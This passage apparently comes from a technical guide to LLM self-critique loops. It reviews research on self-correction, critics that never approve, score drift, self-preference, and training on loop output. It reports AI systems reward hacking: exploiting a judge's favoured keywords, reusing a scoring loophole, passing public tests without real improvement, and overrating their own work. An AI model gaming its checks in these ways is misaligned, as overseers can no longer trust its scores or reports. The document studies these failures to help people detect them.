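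Newer models may find more. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted one fault in each of 2,000 answers, such as deleting a crucial detail or swapping cause and effect. They then asked two models to improve the answers, with and without simulated user feedback. They repeated the test on answers that real users had complained about. The figures are the percentage of faults fixed:

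| Model | Planted faults, no feedback | Planted faults, with feedback | Real complaints, no feedback | Real complaints, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3 | 95.6 | 70 | 89 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.7 | 77.9 | 26 | 53 |

Gemini 3 Flash's 86.3% is far better than any result on RefineBench, but a single fault planted in an otherwise good answer is an easier target than a model's own omissions. Gemini 3 Flash had also planted the faults itself. The figures for real complaints are less reliable because the automatic marker agreed only weakly with human markers on those complaints.

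In one experiment, Gemini 3 Flash compared pairs of revisions by Qwen3-8B, in which one revision had fixed a fault and the other hadn't. Gemini chose the fixed revision 87.7% of the time when it could fix the same fault itself without feedback, but only 72.2% of the time when it had needed feedback. A critic built from the same model as the writer is therefore likely to be weakest on the faults that the model can't fix without feedback, which are the ones the loop most needs it to catch.

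### Errors in the model's own text

Some errors go unnoticed because of where they appear. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. One example was the claim that 1 + 1 is 3. The "blind spot" is the share of its ability to correct the mistake that a model loses when the mistake is in its own text:

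$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in its own text}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's text}}$$

A model that recovers from 80% of errors in a user's message but only 20% in its own reply would have a blind spot of 75%, the relative drop in its recovery rate. Across 14 open models that answered without first reasoning at length, the average blind spot was 64.5%. These models were able to correct the errors but often didn't when the errors were in their own replies.

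In Tsui's tests, adding the word "Wait" after a mistake reduced models' blind spot for errors in their own text by 89.3% on average. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5% of these errors without "Wait" and 79.3% with it. The blind spot probably comes from training data, since common instruction datasets contain almost no examples of a writer correcting a mistake midway. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on 5,306 texts that did contain such examples cut its blind spot by 76%.

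A model judging its own output carries over the assumptions that caused the error. This is a reason to show the critic each draft in a fresh prompt, as text to be reviewed. *Procedura* (2026), a system that builds 3D models, therefore gives its critic separate instructions and context, even though the critic and builder are the same underlying model.

A fresh prompt may help only a little, however. When Tsui showed models their own real mistakes as if someone else had made them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%, possibly because they didn't know enough to catch the rest. The 64.5% figure comes from planted errors that the models could mostly recognise, so we can't use it to estimate how many of their own errors models would catch in a fresh prompt.

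### What reasoning models changed

Reviewing its own answers can make a model less accurate. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested models that answered a question, reviewed the answer and then answered again. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. Earlier studies had reported gains, but they used the correct answers to decide when to stop. With that help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the same common-sense questions rose to 89.7%. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't properly judge whether their reasoning was correct.

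Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, often check and correct themselves as they go. Tsui found that they had little or no blind spot. On RefineBench, the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B gained 1.4 points over five turns, while the ordinary version lost 1.6. Self-correction is therefore less likely to do harm than it was in 2023, but an extra loop around a reasoning model may also add less, because the model has already corrected the mistakes it can find. DeepSeek-R1 seems to fit this explanation. Its reasoning became 69.7% shorter after the first draft, and in a published example it used a later turn to confirm that its earlier solution was consistent.

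Developers can also train self-critique directly. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes CURE, which trains a model to solve problems, critique its solutions and try again. The trained model improved its answers without an outside critic.

### Faults the model can't fix

A correct critique doesn't guarantee a correct revision. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at each question. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini was given the correct answer, plus the full solution if there was one, and explained the mistake without revealing the answer. Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds, then levelled off below the target, the score a model would get if it acted on all the good feedback. Even the best models finished 15 to 25 points short on AIME 2024 and 3 to 8 points short on graduate-level science questions.

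They then examined the questions that Claude 3.7 never solved, with and without extended reasoning. Depending on the test, the model had not followed clear and accurate feedback in 62.8% to 100% of these failures. The 100% figure comes from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, so it rests on very few cases. On multiple-choice questions, models often kept returning to the same one or two wrong options. It is still unclear why models get stuck. Overconfidence, familiarity with the subject and reasoning length did not predict which questions a model would get stuck on, and different models got stuck on different ones.

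Feedback from a model can be vague or wrong, but loops can also stall when the feedback is exact. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on requirements such as an exact word count, a required word in a certain position or a list of forbidden words. A program checked each draft and reported every remaining violation, and the models could revise up to eight times. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 99.8% of tasks and Claude Opus 5 on 99.0%, but GLM-5.2 succeeded on 75.7% and Qwen3 32B on 56.0%. Llama 3.1 8B matched GLM-5.2 at 75.8%, so size alone doesn't explain the differences. The gaps also changed little when models started from the same drafts. On the word-count tasks, Llama 3.1 8B still beat three other small models by at least 42 points.

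The best current models seem to have nearly solved this problem when feedback is complete and exact. Counting words is also an unusual weakness of language models, so the lower scores may be little evidence of whether a model can add a sentence on kidney damage when told to.

Between 79% and 90% of unsuccessful runs, depending on the type of task, contained a draft identical to an earlier one, and about half or more ended with three identical drafts in a row. Among word-count runs still unsolved after four revisions, the odds of success in the next four were about 95% lower when every draft so far had been a repeat than when none had, after adjusting for how far the draft was from its target.

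Deleting the earlier drafts and feedback from the prompt often stopped the repetition without solving the task. For two small models stuck on word counts, it made the next draft 42 and 49 percentage points more likely to be new, but raised final success by only 11 and 5 points. For some other models, it made repetition worse.

Several remedies are worth trying when the same objection keeps coming back:

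- Make the critique more precise. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) notes that self-critique is often too general to show a model where to make a change. It describes a tool for code that first marks the lines most likely to be wrong.
- Rule out old answers. In *Feedback Friction*, raising the temperature each round barely helped. Drawing 25 new answers and discarding any that had already failed helped more, although accuracy still fell short of the target.
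- Stop when a draft repeats. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) recommends a fixed number of repairs, a stop on repetition, and then a stronger model or a person.

If the ibuprofen assistant keeps leaving out the kidney warning after the critic has flagged the omission, a simpler option is for a pharmacist to write the sentence and a program to add it to the answer.

The model can also fail at both finding errors and fixing them. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026), models checked their programs by predicting their output, then revised them. Without extra training, Qwen3-32B and another open model, CWM, did slightly worse with this method than when they answered once. They often predicted the output wrongly, and they also ignored the feedback.

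### A critic that is never satisfied

A critic may object to every draft because its prompt requires it to. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) describes a method in which the critic must name exactly three flaws in each draft, which prevents an empty reply that everything is fine. That may be reasonable for the method's single revision, but a loop that stops only when this critic finds nothing wrong would never stop. Given a good answer about ibuprofen, the critic might call the kidney warning too alarming in one round and too mild in the next.

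A critic that is too strict can have the same effect without such a prompt. If it rejects 90% of good drafts and its mistakes are independent, it will reject five good drafts in a row 59% of the time. The user then gets the fallback even though every draft met the standard.

Confident but mistaken objections can also make an answer worse. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) describes a geometry problem whose correct answer was 17. The reviewer said the reasoning was flawed and cited an irrelevant theorem, and the model changed its answer to 7. The weakest reviewer in the study often erred the other way, repeating the solution's reasoning in polished language and declaring it correct. In one case it approved an answer of 6 when the correct answer was 133.

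Neutral wording in the review prompt is not a reliable fix. Huang and colleagues tried three review prompts with Llama 2. Its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 62.0% to 43.5% in one round with a prompt to "report any serious problems", and to 58.0% with a neutral prompt only to verify the answer and explain. But the neutral prompt did more damage on common-sense questions, where accuracy fell from 64.0% to 24.0%, compared with a fall to 37.5% with the first prompt.

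Designers therefore need to test the critic's prompt on drafts that people have already approved. If it rejects many of them, the prompt should explicitly allow "no fault found" and make the critic tie each objection to a quotation or to a missing item on a fixed checklist. Grading objections by severity helps too. *Procedura*'s loop ends when the critic reports no high-severity issue, so minor complaints can't keep it running. In later rounds, the critic could check only whether the revision resolves its earlier objections and introduces no serious new fault.

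Sometimes the critic keeps rejecting drafts because its prompt states the requirements more clearly than the writer's prompt does. Huang and colleagues found this in a constrained writing task from the Self-Refine experiments. With the original first prompt, the loop raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When they stated the requirements fully in the first prompt, a single draft scored 81.8, and running the loop lowered the score to 75.1. The writer's first prompt should therefore include the same criteria as the critic's.

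### Text that settles, and text that never does

When a prompt asks a model only to improve a text, the revisions may shrink to nothing whether or not the text meets the standard. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, GPT-5.5 revised 50 abstracts from a machine learning conference ten times each. The prompt asked for clearer, more concise writing with all the technical content preserved. The size of each edit was

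$$\Delta_t = \frac{\text{characters changed between version } t \text{ and version } t+1}{\text{length of the longer version}}$$

At temperature zero, which amounts to greedy decoding, the first revision changed about 6% of the text and the tenth 0.03%. Every abstract reached a point where the next version was identical, after 2.6 rounds on average. At the default temperature, all the abstracts came close to settling, but small changes continued. The average edit there followed the curve

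$$\Delta_t \approx 0.0585\,e^{-0.923t} + 0.007$$

Each round's edit, above a floor of 0.7%, was therefore about 40% as large as the one before.

Settling did no harm in this case. Gemini 3.5 Flash compared three versions of each of ten abstracts and chose the final one every time. But the task was to polish the writing, which GPT-5.5 does well, and the prompt told it not to change the content. An answer about ibuprofen revised in the same way could become clear and concise, then stop changing, without mentioning the kidneys. If a settled draft still fails, the loop needs a specific objection or a fresh draft, because another request to improve the text will change almost nothing.

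Other loops keep changing the text without improving it. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026), six models rewrote their own system prompts. Each model could draft a new prompt, test it in conversations, adopt it, or declare that no further change was needed. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made that declaration in all 18 of their runs, usually within a few rounds. GPT-4o made it in one run out of nine.

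Stroganov extended one of GPT-4o's runs to 101 rounds, and it didn't stop. When told to improve itself, GPT-4o typically replaced about 30% of the distinct words in its prompt each round, while the length stayed around 200 to 300 words. A rule that stops the loop when edits are small would not have ended this run. No demonstrated failure prompted the changes. In round 50, GPT-4o kept the same eight sections, replaced words such as "Enhanced" with "Unbounded", and described the result as a significant improvement.

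To see whether the changes mattered, Stroganov had five of the six models answer the same question under the old prompt and the new one. The sixth, Gemini-3 Pro, was no longer available. Each model then judged its own two answers blind, in both orders, and a verdict counted only if it was the same both times:

| Model | Comparisons | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No consistent verdict |
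|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-4o's verdict changed with the order of the answers in all 20 comparisons. The answers may have been equally good, or GPT-4o may have always favoured one position. Either way, it had no sound basis for preferring its new prompts. Grok-4 sometimes added a single phrase, such as "health literacy", and called it a real step forward. GPT-5.1's prompts grew longer, but it judged the older ones better more than twice as often as the newer ones. Most of the Claude models' wins came from their first prompt. Of their six later changes, two were judged better, two were judged worse, and two got no consistent verdict.

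The models that stopped also tested more and discarded more of their drafts. Claude Opus 4.5 held about 14 test conversations per round and discarded 71.6% of its drafts, while GPT-4o held about three and discarded 3.6%. With only six models, this doesn't show that testing causes a loop to stop at the right time, but it suggests that a loop should, by default, keep the old draft unless the new one wins in both presentation orders, and revise only in response to a recorded fault.

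*Procedura* requires a new diagnosis before each edit. Without that requirement, it made 15 edits based on two diagnoses. It also stops when several edits fail to shorten the list of issues.

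## Why scores can rise while quality falls

A stalled loop usually leaves signs in its log, such as the same objection in every round. Drift is harder to notice because the loop's own score keeps rising while true quality stays flat or falls. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for raising a score by exploiting its flaws. The term comes mostly from training, where a model's weights adapt to a flawed reward. In a self-critique loop the weights stay fixed, but the drafts can adapt to the critic in much the same way.

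### A search for text the critic likes

The model revises each draft in response to the critic's comments and scores. Suppose the critic flags the kidney warning in an ibuprofen answer as "alarming". The model softens the warning in the next draft, which scores higher, and then softens it again in the one after. Because the loop favors text that the critic scores highly, the answer can end up hiding the risk even though nobody asked for that.

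Quality can fall even when the loop keeps only revisions that score higher. Let $\Delta q$ be the change in true quality from one revision and $\Delta e$ the change in the critic's error, so that the score changes by $\Delta q + \Delta e$. In this invented example, the two are independent and normally distributed. $\Delta q$ has a standard deviation of 1, and $\Delta e$ has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2.

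| Average effect of a revision on quality | Revisions the loop keeps | Average score change in kept revisions | Average quality change in kept revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, while the draft has obvious faults | 67% | +2.2 | +1.2 |
| −1, once most of them are gone | 33% | +1.5 | −0.5 |

In later rounds, most revisions make the draft worse, but the loop keeps those that appeal to the critic enough to raise the score anyway. This resembles the winner's curse that arises when choosing among independent drafts, where the highest-scoring draft is often one whose score overstates its quality. The difference is that the loop builds each new revision on the last one it kept, so the harm can accumulate.

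The critic's errors probably do more damage when the same model writes the drafts, because it tends to miss its own mistakes.

### The essay experiment

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Jane Pan and colleagues (2024) tested whether a loop's scores can drift away from quality without any training. They started with 23 personal essays people had written for college applications. One model acted as both judge and author, under different prompts. The judge scored an essay from 1 to 10 for conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details, style and overall quality, and suggested improvements. The author then rewrote it. Five rounds gave six versions of each essay, counting the original.

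The judge and the author could each see either one or three past rounds. That makes four combinations, so the 23 essays produced 92 sequences for each model, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Three native English speakers with a background in the humanities rated each version using the same rubric, and no rater saw two versions from the same sequence. An "offline" judge, the same model without the dialogue history, also scored each version but did not influence the edits.

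With GPT-3.5, the judge in the loop and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human ones and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. Conventions was the only criterion on which both scores kept rising. On the other criteria, the human scores levelled off after one round or fell in the last few.

In one published series of revisions to an essay about a student learning to lead a choral speaking team, small edits were enough to raise the scores. The first revision mostly replaced words with similar ones, but the judge raised the score for details from 5 to 8. The original had ended lightly, with "Oh, and did I mention that we got into the top 3?" The second revision added two sentences after that line explaining the leadership lesson, and the depth score rose from 7 to 9. The third revision repeated the text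 word for word, but the score for details fell from 9 to 7.

The offline judge's scores stayed close to the human scores. Jane Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and judge exploit the same shortcuts because they are the same model. But the offline judge was also the same model, so sharing a model can't be the whole explanation. A judge that can see its earlier advice may give an essay credit for following it, even if the essay is no better.

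The results for the four combinations also suggest that shared history matters. The gap between the judge's scores and the humans' appeared when both roles saw the same number of past rounds, and it was larger with three rounds than with one. When one role saw more rounds than the other, the gap was not statistically significant. The amount of history alone can't explain this difference, because the unequal settings contained more history than the setting with one round each.

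With GPT-4, the gap was smaller. Human scores lagged behind the judge's in the middle rounds but rose later.

The experiment covers one subjective task, and all four combinations reuse the same 23 essays. With so few essays, a gap that isn't statistically significant could still be real. Both models are about three years old, and no one seems to have directly replicated the experiment on models from 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether a shared history would mislead a current model as much.

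### Self-bias over ten rounds

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured how far models overrate their own work. They defined self-bias as the average difference between the score a model gives its output, $\hat\theta_i$, and the output's true quality, $\theta_i$:

$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\mathbb{E}[\hat\theta_i]-\theta_i\right)$$

Six models revised translations for up to ten rounds, and some also revised solutions to mathematics problems and short texts that had to include a list of words. A perfect translation scored 0. Each minor error cost 1 point and each major error 5, down to −25. For most of the translations, an automatic comparison with a reference translation stood in for true quality. For a sample of 50 translations from Yoruba, a graduate student marked the errors by hand:

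| Model | Self-bias before revision | Self-bias after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

By the student's marks, none of the three models' translations had measurably improved.

In one example, the correct translation was about four-month-old mice that were no longer diabetic. GPT-4 first wrote about "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes". Both GPT-4 and the human marker scored this at −11. Two revisions later, the translation was "Presently, we have four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes". The human score was still −11, but GPT-4 now gave it a perfect 0.

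The loop raised the translations' scores on an automatic measure of fluency and understandability, but it did not make them more accurate. Xu and colleagues also had models paraphrase 100 translations produced by another system. The paraphrases were less accurate than the original translations, but all three models tested overrated them more, or underrated them less, than the originals. If the ibuprofen assistant behaved this way, its answers could become smoother each round without becoming safer.

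This loop kept a revision only if the model's own score improved, so some of the growth in bias comes from the selection effect described above. The models also knew these languages less well, which made mistakes harder for them to spot. Revision did help on the word-list task, where the share of GPT-3.5's texts that included every required word rose from about 2% to 20% by around the fifth round, though the model's own estimate rose faster.

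### Harms that the score leaves out

A loop can also do harm when its score is accurate. In *Feedback loops with language models drive in-context reward hacking*, Alexander Pan and colleagues (2024) had a model revise tweets repeatedly to increase engagement. According to Jane Pan and colleagues' summary, the tweets became more toxic as engagement from simulated people rose. Toxicity wasn't part of the goal, so nothing in the loop worked against it. Similarly, if the ibuprofen critic scored only clarity and reassurance, a loop could improve both by removing the warning.

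Scores based on running code have this problem too. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, three frontier models repeatedly optimised programs against a public set of tests, while the experimenters held back more realistic tests. On one benchmark, 73.8% of optimisations improved the public score without improving the realistic one, as did 46.8% on another. The share of such false gains rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Prompting the agents to critique their own work cut false gains by 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases on the first benchmark. It had no consistent effect on the second, and in some settings it increased false gains.

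### Newer models and their own text

The closest modern counterpart to the essay experiment is Rohan Alexander's *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026). Seven current models each wrote data science projects, graded their own and one another's against a 26-item rubric, and revised twice after feedback. The average score rose from 59% to 76%, with 13 points gained in the first revision and 5 in the second.

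Most of the gain remained when the six models that hadn't written the project graded it. The average score they gave rose from 58% to 73%. Two more rounds of work without any feedback raised it to 65%, so nearly half the gain came from more time and tool calls. The writer began each round in a new session with its files and the latest feedback, so these loops didn't share a history. They show that a loop can improve real work, but they don't test the conditions under which GPT-3.5 drifted.

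On average, a model scored its own final project 9 points higher than the other six did, but the differences between models were large:

| Model | Own score minus the other six models' average |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +37 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +23 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +8 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | +4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −1 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −7 |

The models tended to be lenient or harsh with all answers, including their own, so a model's overrating of itself isn't a clean measure of self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* makes the related point that in early studies, a model that always preferred its own answers to a much weaker model's may have been right.

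*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) avoids both problems by comparing how a judge ranks its own medical answer with how outside judges rank it. Every judge in its main single-answer test ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did, even after accounting for leniency and answer order. That is worrying for the ibuprofen assistant, but a fixed preference wouldn't by itself make scores rise from round to round.

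Scores might rise while quality falls because revised drafts often get longer. In Alexander's study, the median paper grew from about 3,600 words to 4,300 over the three rounds. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* found that judges' preference for their own output grew with its length on health questions and programming tasks. This preference was also stronger when a judge recognised the text as its own.

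### Which remedies help

Hiding the history from the critic is easy and has reasonable support. It kept the offline judge close to the human raters in the essay experiment, and *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) found that showing judges the exchange behind an answer changed their ratings of identical text, though the direction of the change differed by judge. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts, had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them, and measured the results by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that were correct. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, a single review in the session that had produced the text scored 27.1%, and a second review in that same session scored 21.7%. A fresh session therefore clearly helped only in comparison with a repeated review.

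Hiding the history from the critic is not enough by itself. Xu and colleagues' critics saw only the latest draft or feedback, and their bias still grew. Hiding the history also conflicts with the earlier suggestion that a critic in later rounds should check whether its own objections have been met. Designers can separate the two tasks by having one call check the draft against the list of objections and another score it after seeing only the question, the standard and the draft. The second call's score decides whether the draft passes.

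Clearing the drafting model's history may help too. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five models with persistent memory played a series of games that had a loophole in the scoring. Three found the loophole, usually after several games, and almost always used it again after the first time. The other two never used it in that setup.

A critic from another model family may find different errors, but only if it is good enough. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used the same planted errors. GPT-5.4 scored 32.3%, not significantly better than Claude in a fresh session, and the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24.0%. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two by Claude. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so much of the gain may come from using a better reviewer. The 56.7% was also the best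 result from several possible pairings of runs, and the worst was 44.7%.

Alexander's results also suggest that the critic's ability matters. The other models gave Haiku 4.5's final projects an average score of 45% when Opus 5.5 had provided the feedback, and 36% when Haiku had critiqued itself. GPT-6 Sol's projects scored 95% after feedback from Opus and 91% after feedback from Haiku. Feedback from a weaker model in another family could therefore be worse than the model's own critique.

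Models from different families share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. In the training study *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), outputs that came to fool a model's own judgment also fooled a judge from another family.

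The evidence for changing the rubric is weaker. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, removing the rubric did not reduce self-preference, and revealing which model wrote each answer reduced it by only about 8%. Repairing a rubric can remove a known loophole, as Gallego's experiment showed, but the loop can find another. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimiser that discovered its judge favoured certain keywords and changed the prompt so that every explanation opened with boilerplate full of them. This raised the score without adding meaning.

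Limiting the number of rounds is probably the most reliable of the simple remedies, since it leaves less time for drift and uses less compute. Human raters saw most of the improvement in the essays after one round, and Alexander's models gained most from their first revision. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewriting scientific papers without changing their content raised some AI reviewers' scores, but the gains shrank after the second pass. The first revision can still go wrong, though, and the right number of rounds varies by task.

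Longer loops can work when revision brings in new evidence. In *AppliedScientist*, Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had an AI system revise 30 research papers, most of them rejected, over five rounds. The system could run new experiments and kept its full history, while its AI reviewer saw only the latest version. A separate AI reviewer, whose scores never reached the loop, also rated later versions higher. The revisions resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution but only 2 of 18 in the underlying idea. Without human ratings of the revised papers, both reviewers may have rewarded the same superficial changes, but new experiments are a better reason for scores to rise than rewording is.

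External feedback can also make a drifting loop useful. When Xu and colleagues replaced self-critique with feedback from a model that had access to the reference translation, the translations improved steadily. The model marked errors but did not correct them. A pharmacist's checklist could provide similar feedback for the ibuprofen assistant.

### Auditing a running loop

To detect drift, designers need an outside judge, meaning a person, test or separate model that never influences the loop. For the ibuprofen assistant, the judges could be pharmacists. An audit could go as follows:

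1. Choose 100 questions that each need a safety warning, and run a copy of the loop on them.
2. Make the loop write five drafts for every question, even if an early one passes. Otherwise, the later rounds would contain only the harder questions.
3. Have pharmacists score all the drafts against the standard without seeing the round number or the critic's score. No pharmacist should see two drafts for the same question.
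4. Have the same critic score each draft again in a fresh session, without the history.
5. Compare how the average scores change from one draft to the next.

Suppose the invented results are:

| Draft | Critic in the loop | Same critic, no history | Pharmacists | Change in pharmacists' score | Answers missing a needed warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 | 6.0 | 5.9 | – | 31 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 7.0 | +1.1 | 12 |
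| 3 | 8.2 | 7.5 | 7.2 | +0.2 | 11 |
| 4 | 8.7 | 7.4 | 6.9 | −0.3 | 15 |
| 5 | 9.0 | 7.1 | 6.4 | −0.5 | 22 |

If the change for a single question has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the 95% interval around each average change is about ±0.3. The first revision clearly helped, the second may have done nothing, and the last clearly made the answers worse. The designers should stop trusting a rise in the loop's score after draft 2. They could allow one revision, then use a fresh draft or the fallback if the answer still fails.

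A pass mark of 8 wouldn't have stopped this loop in time, because the average score doesn't reach it until draft 3, when the score has already stopped tracking quality. Comparing only the first and last drafts would also be misleading, because draft 5 is still half a point better than draft 1.

The gap between the critic's scores and the pharmacists' grows from 0.2 points to 2.6 by draft 5. This growth matters because a constant gap would be easy to correct. If the critic had scored every draft 2 points too high, the designers could raise the pass mark by 2. At draft 5, the critic without history scores 1.9 points lower than the critic in the loop, so hiding the history would remove most of the gap. The other 0.7 points come from faults that the critic misses or underrates even in a fresh session.

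The sample needs to be fairly large. With 23 questions, the number of essays in Jane Pan and colleagues' experiment, the margin of error would be about ±0.6, and the fall at draft 5 could be due to chance. Designers should also count serious failures separately, since a few dangerous answers among many polished ones may barely lower the average.

A separate model is cheaper than a panel of pharmacists, but it needs testing first. Alexander planted faults in a strong project and had all seven models grade it. A false headline result lowered the average score only from 95% to 92%, and two models still gave the project 100%. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that errors were correlated even between two kinds of automated judge. Before relying on a model as the outside judge, the designers should repeat the earlier test of deleting the kidney warning from a good answer.

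If the designers use the audit to rewrite the critic's prompt, they need new questions for the next audit. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge tuned on 15 software projects agreed with people 80% of the time on those projects, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54. The designers should also repeat the audit whenever the model changes, and between audits they can send pharmacists a sample of accepted answers from each round.

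## Training a model on what the loop produces

A self-critique loop makes each user wait while it drafts, scores and redrafts, even if someone has already asked the same question. Developers can avoid this delay by running the loop in advance and training the model on the results. The drafts and critiques are then needed only once, to make the training data, and the model learns to write the kind of first draft the loop would have accepted.

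Developers can train a model on the loop's output in two main ways. In fine-tuning, they collect the accepted drafts or final revisions and train the model to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question, the critic scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. Reinforcement learning can keep improving the model as its answers change, but it also creates more chances to reinforce answers that score well only because of weaknesses in the critic.

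Even simple fine-tuning can reinforce the critic's mistakes. Suppose developers resample until a draft passes, train the model on the accepted drafts, and repeat. Suppose also that training works perfectly, so the new model's first drafts have the same mix of good and bad as the accepted ones. At the start, 20% of the original model's first drafts are good, and the critic passes 90% of good drafts and 30% of bad ones. If every bad draft has the same 30% chance of passing, each round triples the odds that a draft is good.

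Now suppose 10% of the first drafts lack only the kidney warning, and the critic never detects that omission. It passes 20% of the other bad drafts, so its overall false acceptance rate is still 30% at the start.

| Rounds of training | Good drafts, if every bad draft is equally likely to pass | Good drafts, if the critic always misses the omission | Drafts missing the kidney warning in that second case |
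|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 24% |
| 2 | 69% | 56% | 34% |
| 3 | 87% | 58% | 40% |
| 4 | 95% | 56% | 43% |

After four rounds, the critic would pass 94% of drafts from the model that is right 56% of the time, but only 87% from the model that is right 95% of the time.

### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, combined fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They worked at Anthropic and started with an assistant that human feedback had trained only to be helpful, so it often complied with harmful requests. The fine-tuning stage went as follows:

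1. The assistant answers a prompt designed to draw out harm. In one example, someone wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app.
2. It critiques its answer under a principle drawn at random from a list of 16.
3. It rewrites the answer to remove the harm. In the example, the revision calls the plan an invasion of privacy and advises against it.
4. It repeats the critique and revision until it has made four revisions. There is no pass mark.
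5. The developers fine-tune a pretrained model on the revisions from every round, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

This stage used 182,831 harmful prompts. People had written 42,496 of them and a model generated the rest.

For reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt. A feedback model took both answers and a principle as input and gave the probability that each answer was the better one. Bai and colleagues used these probabilities to train a preference model, which supplied the reward. They trained it on 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so people provided no labels about harm.

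Letting the feedback model reason before each choice pushed its probabilities close to 0% or 100%, and training on those probabilities produced extreme answers. Limiting them to between 40% and 60% worked better.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant more harmless than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harm. It also almost never gave evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". The comparison may favour the new method, because Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, while the older assistant learned from labels collected under instructions that tended to reward evasion.

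The written critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and they seem to have added little to harmlessness in large models, which scored nearly the same when they revised without a critique. The first revision usually removed most of the harm. Later revisions kept raising the harmlessness score, while a separate helpfulness score fell.

Too much reinforcement learning also caused a form of reward hacking. Over-trained models responded too harshly to harmful prompts or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, though Bai and colleagues judged this only by reading the answers.

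### Self-Rewarding Language Models

The preference model in Constitutional AI stays fixed during reinforcement learning. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, wanted the judge to improve along with the writer, so they used one model for both. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to evaluate an answer. Each round then had three steps:

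1. The model writes four answers to each new prompt.
2. It scores each answer from 0 to 5, three times, and averages the scores.
3. Developers pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest and train the model by DPO, the preference method described earlier, to favour the higher one.

Training only on the best answers didn't help, so the model seems to have needed the contrast with worse ones.

| Model | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings when judging | Average answer length, relative to the starting model |
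|---|---|---|---|
| After the initial fine-tuning | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1.0 |
| After one round | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1.4 |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2.3 |

GPT-4 judged the comparisons, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the wins may be due to longer answers. In a small blind comparison, the researchers themselves also preferred the later models. The gains didn't extend to mathematics or logical reasoning, which suggests that the training mostly helped the model use existing knowledge.

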